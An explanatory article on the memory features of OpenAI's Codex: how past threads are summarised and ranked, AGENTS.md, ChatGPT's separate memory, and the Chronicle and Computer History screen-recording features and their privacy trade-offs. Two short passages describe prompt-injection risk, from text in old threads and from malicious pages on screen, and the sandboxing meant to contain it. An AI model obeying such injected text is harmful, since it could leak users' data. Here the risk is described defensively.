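# Memory and proactive task suggestions in OpenAI's Codex

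## What did OpenAI add to Codex in April 2026?

Codex is an AI agent from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. An agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, run programs and change things on a computer as well as produce text. OpenAI launched Codex in 2025 for software development, and people now also use it for reports, spreadsheets and other office work. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI announced three additions that make Codex less dependent on new instructions: it can remember past sessions, return to a task later without a new prompt, and suggest what the user might do next.

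### Threads, context and the blank start

Codex is available as a desktop app, a command-line program, an extension for code editors, and a cloud version that runs on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI launched the desktop app in February 2026 and extended it to Windows in March. In every version, the user types a prompt and Codex then works in a loop. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex does roughly the following. It calls the model, carries out the actions in the model's output (reading a file, editing one, running a command), and calls the model again with the results, until the task is complete or the user cancels it.

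OpenAI calls such a session a *thread*. It consists of a prompt and all the outputs and tool calls that follow, and it can include more prompts. A developer might ask for a new feature, ask for tests of it in the same thread, and return days later to continue.

The *context* is the text the model receives when it produces its next output. In Codex this includes the user's messages, the contents of files, the output of commands, and a running record of what Codex has done and still has to do. All of it must fit within the context window, a limit that varies by model. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models available in December 2026, the default is 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On long tasks Codex may *compact* the context by summarising the relevant material and discarding the rest. Compaction allows a single thread to continue, but it doesn't carry information over to the next thread.

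That matters because the context is the model's only source of facts about a particular user. Working through a thread does not change the model, and a new thread starts with a new context. That context contains nothing from earlier threads unless some extra mechanism adds it.

Suppose that on Monday a developer asks Codex to run a project's tests, and Codex fails for an hour until the developer explains that the tests need a local copy of the database. When the developer opens a new thread on Tuesday, Codex can still read the code on disk, but it no longer has the explanation or the record of what failed. Unless the developer explains again, Codex will spend another hour on the same failed attempts.

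Developers already had a manual remedy for this. They could write standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex automatically loads into its context when it starts work. The file typically covers how to run and test the project, what conventions the team follows and what Codex must not do. A developer can keep one file for personal defaults, another for a whole repository (a project's folder of code) and more for individual subfolders. If they conflict, Codex follows the file closest to the current folder. OpenAI advises users to update the file when Codex makes the same mistake twice. This works only if somebody notices the mistake and writes the rule down.

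Context can also come from other services. A plugin is an add-on that lets Codex read from or act in a service such as Slack, Gmail or Notion. It may package reusable instructions for a particular kind of work together with connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. Plugins were still new in April. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) date the Codex plugin directory to 26 March, three weeks before the announcement.

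### The announcement of 16 April

OpenAI described the update in a post on its website, *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). Most of the post covers features unrelated to memory or initiative. Codex could now operate Mac apps with its own cursor, open web pages in a built-in browser, generate images, use more than 90 additional plugins, and handle more of a developer's routine work, such as responding to review comments on GitHub. The three additions related to memory and initiative appear in a short passage under the heading "Carry work forward over time".

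**Memory.** OpenAI released a preview of a feature that carries information from earlier threads into later ones. The post lists personal preferences, corrections, and "information that took time to gather". The database explanation in the example above would fit the last two categories. OpenAI's *Memories*, a documentation page from May 2026, also lists recurring workflows, project conventions, known pitfalls and tech stacks (the languages and tools a project uses). In outline, Codex summarises past threads into files on the user's computer and supplies those summaries to new threads.

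In the same documentation, OpenAI advises teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or in their project's documents, and to treat memories as a "helpful local recall layer". This makes sense because a person decides what goes into AGENTS.md, and Codex loads it automatically. With memories, a model selects what seems worth keeping and may miss an important rule.

OpenAI also says in the post that memory helps future tasks finish faster, and to a quality that previously required "extensive custom instructions", but it gives no measurements to support this. The "preview" label alone gives little idea of how reliable the feature was, because OpenAI grades some Codex features as under development, experimental, beta or stable, and "preview" is not one of those grades.

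**Automations that continue a thread.** An automation is a Codex task that runs on a schedule without a new prompt. Later OpenAI pages also use the term "scheduled tasks". Automations existed before April, but they could now reuse an existing thread, with the context already built up in it. Codex could also schedule future work for itself, restarting a thread later to continue a long task, potentially over days or weeks.

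Memory addresses the blank start of a new thread by carrying over selected information from old ones. A continuing automation avoids starting a new thread. Each run resumes the same conversation, with the earlier work still in context except for whatever compaction has removed. This seems the more natural fit when Codex is following one pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) until the team accepts it. For a preference that should apply to every project, the user needs memory or a standing instruction.

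**Context-aware suggestions.** Codex could now propose work the user hadn't asked for. It uses the user's projects, connected plugins and memory to suggest how to start the working day or where to pick up an earlier project. In OpenAI's example, Codex finds open comments in Google Docs that need the user's attention, pulls related material from Slack, Notion and the codebase, and returns a prioritised list of actions. The user still chooses what to do with the list, but Codex has to look through those sources before the user has named a task.

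OpenAI's post named Slack, Gmail and Notion as places where teams use Codex automations to keep up with fast-moving conversations. Its example of a task suggestion used Google Docs, Slack, Notion and the codebase. The post therefore doesn't show Codex reading a Gmail inbox to suggest a task, though a summary that merges the two passages can give that impression. The post doesn't rule this out either, because suggestions draw on "connected plugins" and OpenAI gave no complete list of them.

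### Who got the features first

OpenAI said more than 3 million developers used Codex each week, but only some of them could try the new features at first. The rollout began on 16 April with desktop app users signed in with a ChatGPT account. Users on Enterprise and Edu plans (for large organisations and educational institutions), and those in the EU and the UK, had to wait for memory and suggestions. OpenAI promised them these features "soon" but gave no date.

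As of May 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed memories as unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK and Switzerland, which was a larger area than the announcement had excluded. Everywhere else, memories were off by default, so eligible users had to turn them on in the settings.

Codex's overall audience grew quickly. On 2 June, OpenAI reported in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about 20 percent of them knowledge workers outside software development. This total is not quite comparable with the April figure, which counts only developers, and neither figure shows how many people had switched memory on.

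### What happened to the product afterwards

The April release was part of a larger plan. OpenAI had confirmed in March that it was working on a desktop "super app" to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas web browser, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. At the April press briefing Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said that the company was building the super app "out in the open" and that this release was about developers. Within three months the Codex app had a new name, which is why instructions from the spring no longer match what users see. The main changes were these:

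- 20 April 2026: OpenAI released Chronicle, a research preview that built memories from images of the user's screen. The date comes from the blog gu-log (2026). OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation page for the feature, limited it to subscribers of the Pro plan on macOS who chose to turn it on, and excluded the EU, the UK and Switzerland.

- June 2026: Memories and Chronicle reached the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Now in Europe*, reproduces the changelog entry, which specifies that memories were off by default there. The change cannot have been widely known at the start of the month: on 5 June Vaughan (2026), in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, still listed Chronicle as unavailable in the EU, the UK and Switzerland.

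- 9 July 2026: OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks such as research, documents and spreadsheets, and began merging the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app. It announced both in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The previous ChatGPT desktop app became ChatGPT Classic.

- 16 July 2026: OpenAI rearranged the new app around a switch between ChatGPT and Codex, with Chat and Work both under ChatGPT. Codex kept its own view and its own history.

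- 13 August 2026: Computer History replaced Chronicle. OpenAI had rebuilt the feature and not simply renamed it, as Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, pointed out: it records events such as clicks and typing instead of taking screenshots. A week later, on 20 August, OpenAI opened it to Pro users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

In July, Codex became the new ChatGPT desktop app and still looked like Codex, 9to5Mac reported at the time. People who already had the Codex app only needed to update it. *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, an OpenAI help page from late November 2026, says that their existing Codex chats and projects should remain after the update, and that they can keep Codex as the view that opens first.

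OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a help page current on 1 December 2026, calls the app ChatGPT, or the "ChatGPT desktop app" where OpenAI needs to distinguish it from the website. It still uses the name Codex for the agent that handles software development and technical work, and for that agent's separate view inside the app. The page also says that people can use Codex Cloud to start and continue coding tasks on the web and on mobile devices. The late-November help page still describes Codex as "not selectable on web or mobile", so OpenAI's own pages can lag behind the product by a few days or more. OpenAI has moved the documentation from its developer site to one named ChatGPT Learn, where *GPT-6.2*, a page from November 2026, still uses both names, Codex and ChatGPT Work.

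## How does Codex turn past sessions into memory?

Codex builds its memories in the background, in two stages. In the first, *extraction*, a model summarises each finished thread separately. In the second, *consolidation*, an agent merges those summaries into a small set of text files on the user's computer. A new thread starts with a short digest of the files, and the model can search the rest if it needs to.

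Outsiders can check most of this because OpenAI publishes the code for the local part of Codex. The memory code was in the public repository well before the app announcement of 16 April 2026. *Agent IDE* (2026), an outside copy of the repository, contains a 24 February change in which OpenAI's engineers tightened the model's instructions for looking up and citing memories. *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) explained the system to command-line users on 8 April.

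The fullest account of the design is the README, an explanatory file for developers that OpenAI kept with the code. The 27 April 2026 version differs in some details from the March version, OpenAI's *Memories Pipeline (Core)* (2026). Codex changes quickly, so some file names and numbers from that spring may be out of date.

### Which threads qualify

When the user starts a new thread, Codex looks for old ones to summarise. It does this only if memory is on and it can reach the local database where it tracks threads. The new thread must also be a main thread, not one belonging to a sub-agent (a helper that Codex starts for part of a task), and it can't be an ephemeral session, which Codex doesn't save.

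An old thread then has to pass several tests. The numbers here are the defaults in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* as of April 2026:

- It came from an interactive session, as opposed to, say, a script that calls Codex.
- Nothing has happened in it for at least 6 hours. Users can set this anywhere from 1 to 48 hours.
- It is no more than 30 days old. The highest permitted setting is 90.
- No other Codex process is already summarising it.
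- It fits within the limit of 16 threads per startup, which users can raise to 128.

The idle period is meant to stop Codex from summarising work still in progress. It also keeps a thread the user returns to every few hours out of memory until they leave it alone for long enough. The startup limit can cause further delay, since someone with 40 threads waiting would have to start Codex at least three times before it had processed them all.

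Both stages call a model, which uses some of the user's Codex allowance. According to OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, Codex can therefore skip a round of memory generation when the remaining allowance falls below a set threshold. A heavy user who is often near the limit may build up memories more slowly than a light user.

This timing can delay when Codex remembers something. Suppose the developer explains on Monday that the tests need a local copy of the database, and the thread ends at 5 p.m. The thread becomes eligible for extraction at 11 p.m., but if Codex starts no new session overnight, extraction waits until the developer opens a thread at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Extraction then runs in the background while the new thread is under way, so that thread may well begin without Monday's explanation. The developer can count on Codex having it only in a thread started later that day.

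### Extraction

In the code, a *rollout* is the saved record of a thread. It includes the user's messages, the model's output, and the commands with their results, so it can be very long. Codex first filters out the parts that are irrelevant to memory. It then sends each rollout to a model separately, processing several in parallel.

For each thread, the model returns a detailed memory and a compact summary, and can also add a short label. Codex removes any secrets it recognises, such as passwords or access keys, and stores the result in its local database.

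The model may also find nothing worth keeping. Codex treats that as a successful run with no output and doesn't retry. If a run fails, Codex waits before retrying. When a user resumes an old thread and then leaves it idle, extraction can produce a newer version of that thread's memory, which replaces the old one.

Redaction happens after the model has written its text, so it protects the memory files but doesn't hide a password in the thread from the model that summarises it. OpenAI doesn't treat redaction as complete protection. Its May documentation tells users not to store secrets in memories and to review the files before sharing their Codex folder.

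### Consolidation

After extraction, the database holds one memory per thread, and these memories overlap. Ten threads about the same project might all include the same test command, and an early thread might describe a workaround that a later one made unnecessary. Consolidation is supposed to turn these memories into something a model can use quickly.

Only one consolidation can run at a time. Codex locks the memory folder before it reads or changes anything, since two agents rewriting the same file at once could overwrite each other's work. OpenAI says it uses two stages because extraction can run on many threads in parallel, while changes to the shared files have to happen in sequence.

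Codex then takes these steps:

1. It selects a limited number of memories from the database, by rules that take account of how often and how recently Codex used each one.
2. It writes the selected memories into the memory folder and deletes the summaries of threads that are no longer in the selection.
3. It compares the folder with its state after the last successful consolidation. For this it uses Git, the version-control system that programmers use to track changes in code.
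4. If nothing has changed, it stops there.
5. If something has changed, it writes the differences to a temporary file and starts a sub-agent, which reads that file and updates the consolidated memories.
6. When the sub-agent finishes, Codex deletes the temporary file and records the folder's new state as the baseline for next time.

The sub-agent has no network access, can write only to local files, and can't start other agents. It also never asks the user for approval, which would make little sense for a job the user doesn't see. Blocking network access is a sensible precaution because old threads can contain text from web pages and other outside sources. If the sub-agent wrongly obeyed an instruction in that text, it would have no direct way to send data out.

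*Memory Writing Agent*, a copy of the instructions OpenAI gives this sub-agent, is more specific than the announcement's promise of faster work. It says future agents should solve similar tasks with fewer tool calls and less reasoning, and should reuse proven workflows and verification checklists.

The sub-agent is a language model and can summarise badly. In late February 2026, OpenAI revised the sub-agent's instructions because it was covering too little of the raw material. OpenAI instructed it to work through the raw memories in chunks the first time it builds the files, and added a final check. Even a memory that passes every selection rule can therefore be lost at this point if the sub-agent leaves it out.

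### What is in the memory folder

By default everything goes into `~/.codex/memories/`, a folder inside Codex's own folder in the user's home directory. The main contents, as of April 2026, were these:

- `memory_summary.md` is the short digest. Codex loads it into every new thread that uses memory.
- `MEMORY.md` is the longer reference file. It has a section for each task or group of tasks, with keywords to make searching easier, and its entries include the ID of the thread they came from.
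- `skills/` holds reusable instructions for particular kinds of work.
- `rollout_summaries/` has one summary file for each selected thread.
- `raw_memories.md` holds the detailed memories of the selected threads, newest first.
- `phase2_workspace_diff.md` is the temporary list of changes for the sub-agent.
- `.git` holds the baseline that Codex uses for comparison.

The sub-agent writes the first three. Ordinary code writes the two files of raw material and the list of changes, without a model deciding what goes where. Another part of the folder can hold memories built from screen activity if the user has turned that feature on.

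All projects share this one folder. OpenAI chose this in a February 2026 redesign that ruled out a separate store for each working directory. A preference the user states in one project can therefore help in another, but a habit that was right only for the first project can also carry over. *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline* (Vaughan, 2026) also describes memories kept inside individual repositories. OpenAI's README mentions only the shared folder, and it is the more reliable source on OpenAI's own code.

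The files are plain text, so users can read what Codex has recorded. OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits as the main way to control memory, apparently because the sub-agent rewrites the consolidated files as it works and a hand-written line isn't linked to any thread in the database.

### How a memory gets into a new thread

Codex puts a little information from the folder into the context at the start and makes more available on request, an approach OpenAI calls "progressive disclosure." Loading the whole folder would take up space the model needs for the current task, and most of the hundreds of old threads would be irrelevant to it.

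When a thread starts, Codex adds instructions about memory and the text of `memory_summary.md` to the context. According to Mem0, a company that sells memory software for AI agents, Codex truncates the summary if it is too long. In late February, OpenAI revised the summary so that part of it serves as an index to the longer file, with a separate structure for the last three days.

The model then decides whether to look further. If something in the digest seems relevant, the model searches `MEMORY.md` by keyword, and it can open the summary of a particular thread for more detail. In the running example, the digest might contain only a pointer to notes on running the project's tests. Unless the model looks up those notes, it will miss the saved explanation about the local database and have to work out the problem again.

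The model's instructions require it to cite the source of any memory it uses. Codex reads the citation and updates the database. According to *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the code from June 2026, Codex adds one to the memory's usage count and sets its date of last use to the current date. Codex can do this because the thread IDs in `MEMORY.md` connect a line in a merged file to the original record in the database.

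The citation count is therefore only a rough measure of a memory's usefulness. It doesn't change when the model uses a memory without citing it, and it goes up even when the model cites a memory that doesn't help. A false memory can also collect citations for as long as the model treats it as true.

### Which memories survive

Each time it consolidates, Codex checks when it last used each memory or, if it has never used the memory, when the memory was written. It ignores memories whose date is too old and ranks the rest by usage count, highest first, with ties going to the more recent date. It then selects memories from the top of the ranking to fill the available places.

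Suppose the limit is 30 days, there are three places, and the database holds four memories:

| Memory | Times used | Relevant date | Within 30 days? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | last used 20 days ago | yes | 1 |
| B | 0 | written 2 days ago | yes | 3 |
| C | 1 | last used 3 days ago | yes | 2 |
| D | 7 | last used 45 days ago | no | none |

Codex drops D first, even though it has the highest usage count of the four, because it compares counts only among memories within the time limit. It ranks the others A, C, B and keeps all three. C ranks below A despite being much more recent because Codex uses the date only to break ties.

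With only two places, B would drop out as well. It is the newest of the four and may contain exactly what the user explained the day before yesterday, but it has no record of use. It is also hard for B to get one, because its text doesn't reach the memory files while it is unselected, so the model can't cite it. B stays in the database and can still be selected if a place opens up, but it drops out too if that doesn't happen within 30 days of Codex writing it.

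For most people, the time limit probably removes far more memories than the ranking does. The 30-day limit in the example is the real default, but the real number of places is far higher. As of April 2026, OpenAI set it at 256, with a maximum of 4,096. Someone would need to produce more than eight memories a day for a month to fill 256 places with ones that Codex has never used. Heavy users who run many threads in parallel could do this, especially since memories in regular use keep their places indefinitely.

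These defaults seem to have lasted at least into the summer. Writing in August, Vaughan (2026) still gave 30 days as the limit for unused memories and noted that Codex also deletes expired records from its database in batches. The September version of OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration file, still has a memories section, but it shows only three on/off settings and none of the numerical limits.

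Vaughan objects that the rule treats all memories alike. He compares it with ScrubJay-MEM, a proposed memory system for coding agents in which different kinds of information fade at different speeds. Knowledge of how to do something keeps half its weight after two weeks, while details of a specific task keep only a quarter after three days. Codex applies the same limit of 30 days since last use to "the user prefers short commit messages" and "the login page is broken today", though the second may be wrong by the evening.

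This is a fair criticism of the selection rule, but Codex can also drop information when the sub-agent updates the merged file. The sub-agent can correct the file when a newer thread contradicts an older one. According to Vaughan's account from April, it can also use the usage statistics to keep frequently cited facts and make the others less prominent. How well it does this depends on the model and is much harder to predict than the effect of a 30-day limit.

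Forgetting a thread also takes two steps. When D drops out of the selection, Codex removes D's summary file and its entry in `raw_memories.md`. Anything the sub-agent wrote into `MEMORY.md` based on D stays until the sub-agent removes it. In March, Codex kept the material from dropped threads in the folder for one more round so that the sub-agent could see what to remove. By the end of April, Codex was deleting that material immediately, and the sub-agent read about the deletion in the list of changes. Codex then deletes the list before saving the new baseline, so the removed text doesn't stay in the folder's Git history.

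### Why binding rules belong in AGENTS.md

These steps help explain why OpenAI advises keeping required guidance in AGENTS.md. A team might have a rule against changing the structure of its live database without a written plan for undoing the change, and a developer might mention that rule to Codex in a thread in March. For Codex to follow it in a later thread, the extraction model has to record it, and the sub-agent has to keep it when merging the files. The rule then has to appear in the summary, or the model has to search for it with the right keyword. If the developer doesn't work on the database again until May, the memory will probably have expired.

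That last problem is the most serious for a rule of this kind, because the time limit removes whatever nobody has needed lately, and some of the most important rules apply only a few times a year.

Codex's memory files are on one developer's computer, so a colleague's copy of Codex won't have the rule. According to slides from UT Austin on memory for coding agents, "Project facts must travel with the checkout", meaning the copy of the project that each developer downloads. An AGENTS.md file in the repository is included in each checkout, and the team can review changes to it as they do changes to the code.

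According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex loads a project's instruction files in a fixed order. It starts at the top folder and works down to the current one, taking at most one file from each folder. It joins the files in that order, so the one closest to the current folder comes last and takes precedence.

By default, Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB (about 32,000 characters of plain English). OpenAI's sample configuration still showed this default in September 2026. Because Codex starts from the top, it leaves out the files closest to the current folder, which are often the most relevant. A team with a very long general file could therefore lose its specific rules. OpenAI recommends keeping the main file short and accurate, and moving details into separate documents that it refers to. The UT Austin slides give another reason to keep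 it short, which is that every line Codex always loads takes up context in every future session, even when it is irrelevant.

Memory is better suited to things nobody would bother to write down. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive*, points to personal preferences and corrections the user makes mid-session. A developer who likes explanations before code has no reason to put that preference in a file the whole team shares. The explanation about the test database could go in either memory or AGENTS.md. Memory may save this one developer from repeating it, but if everyone on the project needs the same local copy, a line in AGENTS.md will help all of them from the first thread.

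### ChatGPT's separate memory

ChatGPT also has a memory, which is older than Codex's and belongs to the user's account, not to a computer. It began as a list of facts that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT also draw on past conversations, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from the chat history.

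On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of this process. According to Vaughan, the earlier version only supplemented the list of saved facts, while the new one is the basis of the whole memory. It also revises facts as they go out of date. For instance, if a user mentions in June that they are moving house in July, ChatGPT should treat the move as past by August.

"Dreaming" and Codex's two stages both condense old conversations in the background, without the user asking, but they use different material. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from June 2026, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's ChatGPT library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Codex's pipeline uses Codex threads, so it draws mostly on records of work on particular files and projects.

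ChatGPT's memory is stored on OpenAI's servers and is available wherever the user signs in. Codex's memory files are stored on the computer where the threads ran, so a developer who uses Codex on a desktop and a laptop builds up two separate sets. Mem0 reports that OpenAI has said memory also persists across Codex's cloud sessions, but hasn't explained the storage or settings for cloud sessions in nearly as much detail.

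In June 2026, Codex's memory and ChatGPT's memory were still largely separate. Vaughan wrote the day after the "dreaming" upgrade began that Codex's local files and ChatGPT's cloud memory did not fully merge. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Feature request*, a user who often planned coding projects in ChatGPT and then carried them out in Codex asked for an option to give each product access to relevant context from the other.

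The July merger of the desktop apps did not by itself create a common memory or a shared conversation history. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation, given when it launched its new Work agent, that cloud conversations did not appear in the desktop version and that desktop threads and local files stayed on the user's computer. Willison called this an unsuccessful attempt at clarification.

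Computer History, a Mac feature that arrived in August, builds memories from screen activity. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* describes it as producing local memory files that both ChatGPT and Codex can use, and Vaughan says the files are stored in Codex's memory folder. Computer History is off by default, and OpenAI requires users to have Memories on before they can use it.

ChatGPT and Codex can share one kind of memory on a Mac, for users who have opted in, but they don't share a single memory across the whole account. OpenAI's June list of sources for ChatGPT's memory doesn't include Codex's files, and its descriptions of the Codex pipeline don't include ChatGPT's saved facts or chat history. Someone who wants Codex to follow a plan from a ChatGPT conversation is still safest putting the plan in the prompt or in a project file.

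## Can Codex also learn from what the user does on screen?

Codex can learn from what the user does on screen, but only on a Mac and only if the user opts in. OpenAI has released two features that extend Codex's memory from its own threads to the user's activity in other apps. Chronicle, a research preview released in April, took screenshots. Computer History, which replaced it in August, records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. With both features, a model on OpenAI's servers summarises the recording. The summaries are saved as text files on the user's Mac, where Codex can look them up in later threads.

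Suppose the developer with the failing tests never explains the problem to Codex, and instead finds the answer on the team's wiki and sets up the local database by hand in a terminal. No Codex thread contains any of this, so the ordinary memory pipeline can't summarise it. A record of the developer's activity might include both the wiki page and the setup.

### Chronicle's screenshots

The Pro plan that Chronicle required cost $200 a month, according to Windows Central, a news site about Microsoft products. Subscribers had to turn on Memories, then Chronicle, and accept a consent notice. They also had to give Codex two macOS permissions. Screen Recording let it capture images, and Accessibility gave it access to the system that screen readers use to read the contents of other apps' windows.

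According to OpenAI's documentation from May, Chronicle saved images of the screen in a temporary folder and periodically started a background Codex session with access to the recent ones. That session could process selected images, text extracted from them, the times involved, and the locations of files on the computer. This processing took place on OpenAI's servers. The resulting memories went into Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting marks) in a folder next to Codex's main memory folder.

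While Chronicle was running, it deleted images more than six hours old. The documentation gives no deadline for deleting images when it wasn't running, so the last ones captured before the user quit the app could presumably stay on the disk longer.

OpenAI said that it didn't keep the images on its servers after processing unless the law required it, and that it didn't use them for training. But when Codex used a memory made from the images in a later session, the memory's text became part of that session, and OpenAI could use it to improve its models if the user's ChatGPT settings allowed this.

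Chronicle's purpose was to spare users from restating what they were working on. They could ask about "this error" without pasting it in, or leave out which tools their team uses for a particular job. If Chronicle showed that the user had been reading a certain Google Doc or Slack conversation, Codex was supposed to open the original instead of relying on the screenshot. A screenshot contains only the visible part of a document and may be out of date an hour later.

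OpenAI gave three warnings about Chronicle. Its background agents used up rate limits quickly, leaving users with less of their allowance for the work they had asked Codex to do. Users could assign the summarising to a different model, such as the small GPT-5.4 mini. Chronicle also increased the risk of prompt injection (text that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction), because text from a malicious web page could reach the model just by being on screen. The memory files were unencrypted, so other programs on the computer could read them.

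### What Computer History records instead

Computer History records clicks, typing and other actions, which OpenAI calls interaction events. It also collects context that apps expose through the macOS accessibility system. It doesn't need the Screen Recording permission, and it doesn't record microphone input, system audio or anything the user does in a private browsing window.

The events go into temporary files on the Mac. Codex then processes them in a session on OpenAI's servers and produces a memory file, which the app also shows as a timeline entry. The user can ask what they were doing before lunch, where they saw a particular document, or what they finished that day. As with Chronicle, ChatGPT or Codex can use an entry to identify a file and then read it directly.

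MacStories' reviewer tried the feature on 14 August, the day after its release, while writing an article about it. A new entry appeared every ten minutes. One described the reviewer editing a file called "computer history.md" in the writing app Obsidian and revising a passage on how Computer History differs from Chronicle. According to the same entry, the reviewer had looked at OpenAI's documentation in Safari, exchanged messages with Federico Viticci, the founder of MacStories, checked the ChatGPT settings, and queued a screenshot for upload to the site's image library.

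Below that summary, the entry had a list of "important non-obvious context", which explained what each file and app was for, and then a more detailed account of the ten minutes. The whole entry was just under 700 words. At that length, an eight-hour day at the computer would produce 48 entries and about 33,000 words.

The entry also shows that Computer History can record some of what is on the screen, even though it doesn't take pictures of it. This isn't obvious from OpenAI's list of recorded events. The entry records that the upload page showed one queued item and a button for uploading it, and that "no completed upload or copied Markdown image link was observed". None of that comes from the user's clicks or typing, so the accessibility system had evidently supplied some of the page's contents.

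When the reviewer asked about the day's work and the conversation with Viticci, Codex answered concisely and correctly. The reviewer then asked Codex to send Viticci the draft, and it found the file and put it in the right Messages conversation. Given the same request, Apple's Siri pasted the article's raw text into a message. But Codex used its separate ability to operate Mac apps to send the file, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the memory contributed. MacStories described the test as a few hours' use and a few contrived examples.

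### What changed between the two versions

The Chronicle column below is based on OpenAI's documentation from May 2026. The Computer History column is based on Tarre's 15 August account of OpenAI's launch documentation.

| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans** | Pro | Pro, Business and Enterprise |
| **What it records** | Images of the screen | Clicks, typing, shortcuts, app switches and context from the accessibility system |
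| **What OpenAI's servers process** | Selected images, text read from them, times and file locations | Interaction events |
| **How long raw recordings stay on the Mac** | Six hours, while Chronicle is running | Up to 48 hours |
| **What OpenAI says it does with raw recordings** | Doesn't keep them after processing, unless the law requires it, or train on them | The same |
| **What remains on the Mac** | Unencrypted text files | Unencrypted text files, until the user deletes them |
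| **Choice of apps and websites** | None described | Users can include or exclude them |

The raw recordings now stay on the Mac for up to eight times as long. A list of events probably reveals less than full-screen images, which capture everything in view, including windows the user isn't working in. But a log of typing could include a sentence that the user deleted before sending, which an occasional screenshot might miss. Tarre reports that the event files are isolated within the ChatGPT app group, a storage area for the app and its related programs. The finished memory files don't have that protection.

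When a chat draws on Computer History, the relevant memories and interaction events can become part of that chat, and OpenAI may use the chat to improve its models if the user's data controls permit it. OpenAI's promise not to train on the event files doesn't cover what later appears in a chat, so someone who wants to keep this material out of training also has to check those controls.

The new version still uses tokens from the user's allowance for every summary. OpenAI said it uses fewer than Chronicle did, but Tarre's report gives no figure.

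These details date from August 2026 and may have changed since. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes have no entry on Computer History between 21 September and 30 October, but that is weak evidence that the feature stayed the same, because OpenAI announced it in a separate changelog for the desktop app. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced a Meetings plugin for the Mac app that takes notes on what people say and deletes the audio once the notes are ready. The plugin gives users a way to have ChatGPT remember spoken discussions, which Computer History leaves out.

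### Pausing, excluding and deleting

As of late August 2026, users could turn Computer History on or off under Settings → Integrations. On Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to grant access, and each member then had to opt in. The feature didn't work for people who used an API key or Amazon Bedrock (Amazon's service for running AI models) instead of a ChatGPT account.

Users can pause recording from the Mac's menu bar, as they could with Chronicle. The lists of included and excluded apps and websites are new. MacStories' reviewer began by excluding the password apps Passwords, 1Password and Keychain Access. OpenAI suggests excluding apps that contain sensitive health, financial or personal information, or pausing recording before using them.

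An exclusion applies only to future activity. If someone excludes their banking site after visiting it, they also have to delete what Computer History has already recorded. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, they can delete single entries or clear the last ten minutes, the last hour, the last day or everything. They can also open the file behind an entry to see its contents. This is a clear improvement on Chronicle, where OpenAI told users to find the right file in a folder and delete or edit it if they wanted Codex to forget something.

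Other people are harder to protect with these settings. OpenAI tells users to turn Computer History off during conversations unless the other people have given express consent, and the reviewer had to agree to pause it during audio and video calls. Pausing takes one click, but the reviewer doubted that many people would comply. Conversations can easily get into the record. In the test, the reviewer excluded three apps at the start but not Messages, and Viticci's name was in the file ten minutes later.

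### The comparison with Microsoft Recall

Recall, a Windows 11 feature for Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, regularly takes snapshots of the screen and lets the user search them. Many Windows users objected to it. Journalists compared Chronicle to Recall as soon as Chronicle appeared, for instance in The Letter Two's *OpenAI's Chronicle Looks a Lot Like Microsoft's Recall* (2026).

Chronicle read whatever was on the screen, including websites, as The Letter Two pointed out. A developer who checked a bank balance between tasks would have needed to pause it first. Windows Central called Chronicle a lighter version of Recall for developers, with a scope "fairly limited to developer workflows", which describes its purpose better than what it captured.

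Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* repeated the comparison in August. Its writer, Cale Hunt, had kept Recall turned off because he disliked the idea of AI taking snapshots of his work, even with a promise that the data would never leave his computer. Computer History takes no snapshots, but Hunt called it "its own little keylogger". Keyloggers are programs that record what someone types, and criminals often use them to steal passwords.

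The promise Hunt mentions is also the main point on which OpenAI's features require more trust than Recall does. Both Chronicle and Computer History send recorded activity to OpenAI's servers to produce the summaries, and send the relevant summaries again when a chat uses them. Users have to rely on OpenAI to discard the raw material as it says it does.

The other common criticism concerns the files that stay on the Mac. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that any program running under the same macOS account could read the memory files. These plain-text files contain a model's summary of the activity. The entry that MacStories published, for example, describes what the reviewer was writing without reproducing the draft. The typing itself goes into temporary event files, which Constantin's full headline confuses with the memory files when it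 says that ChatGPT stores the keystrokes in plain text.

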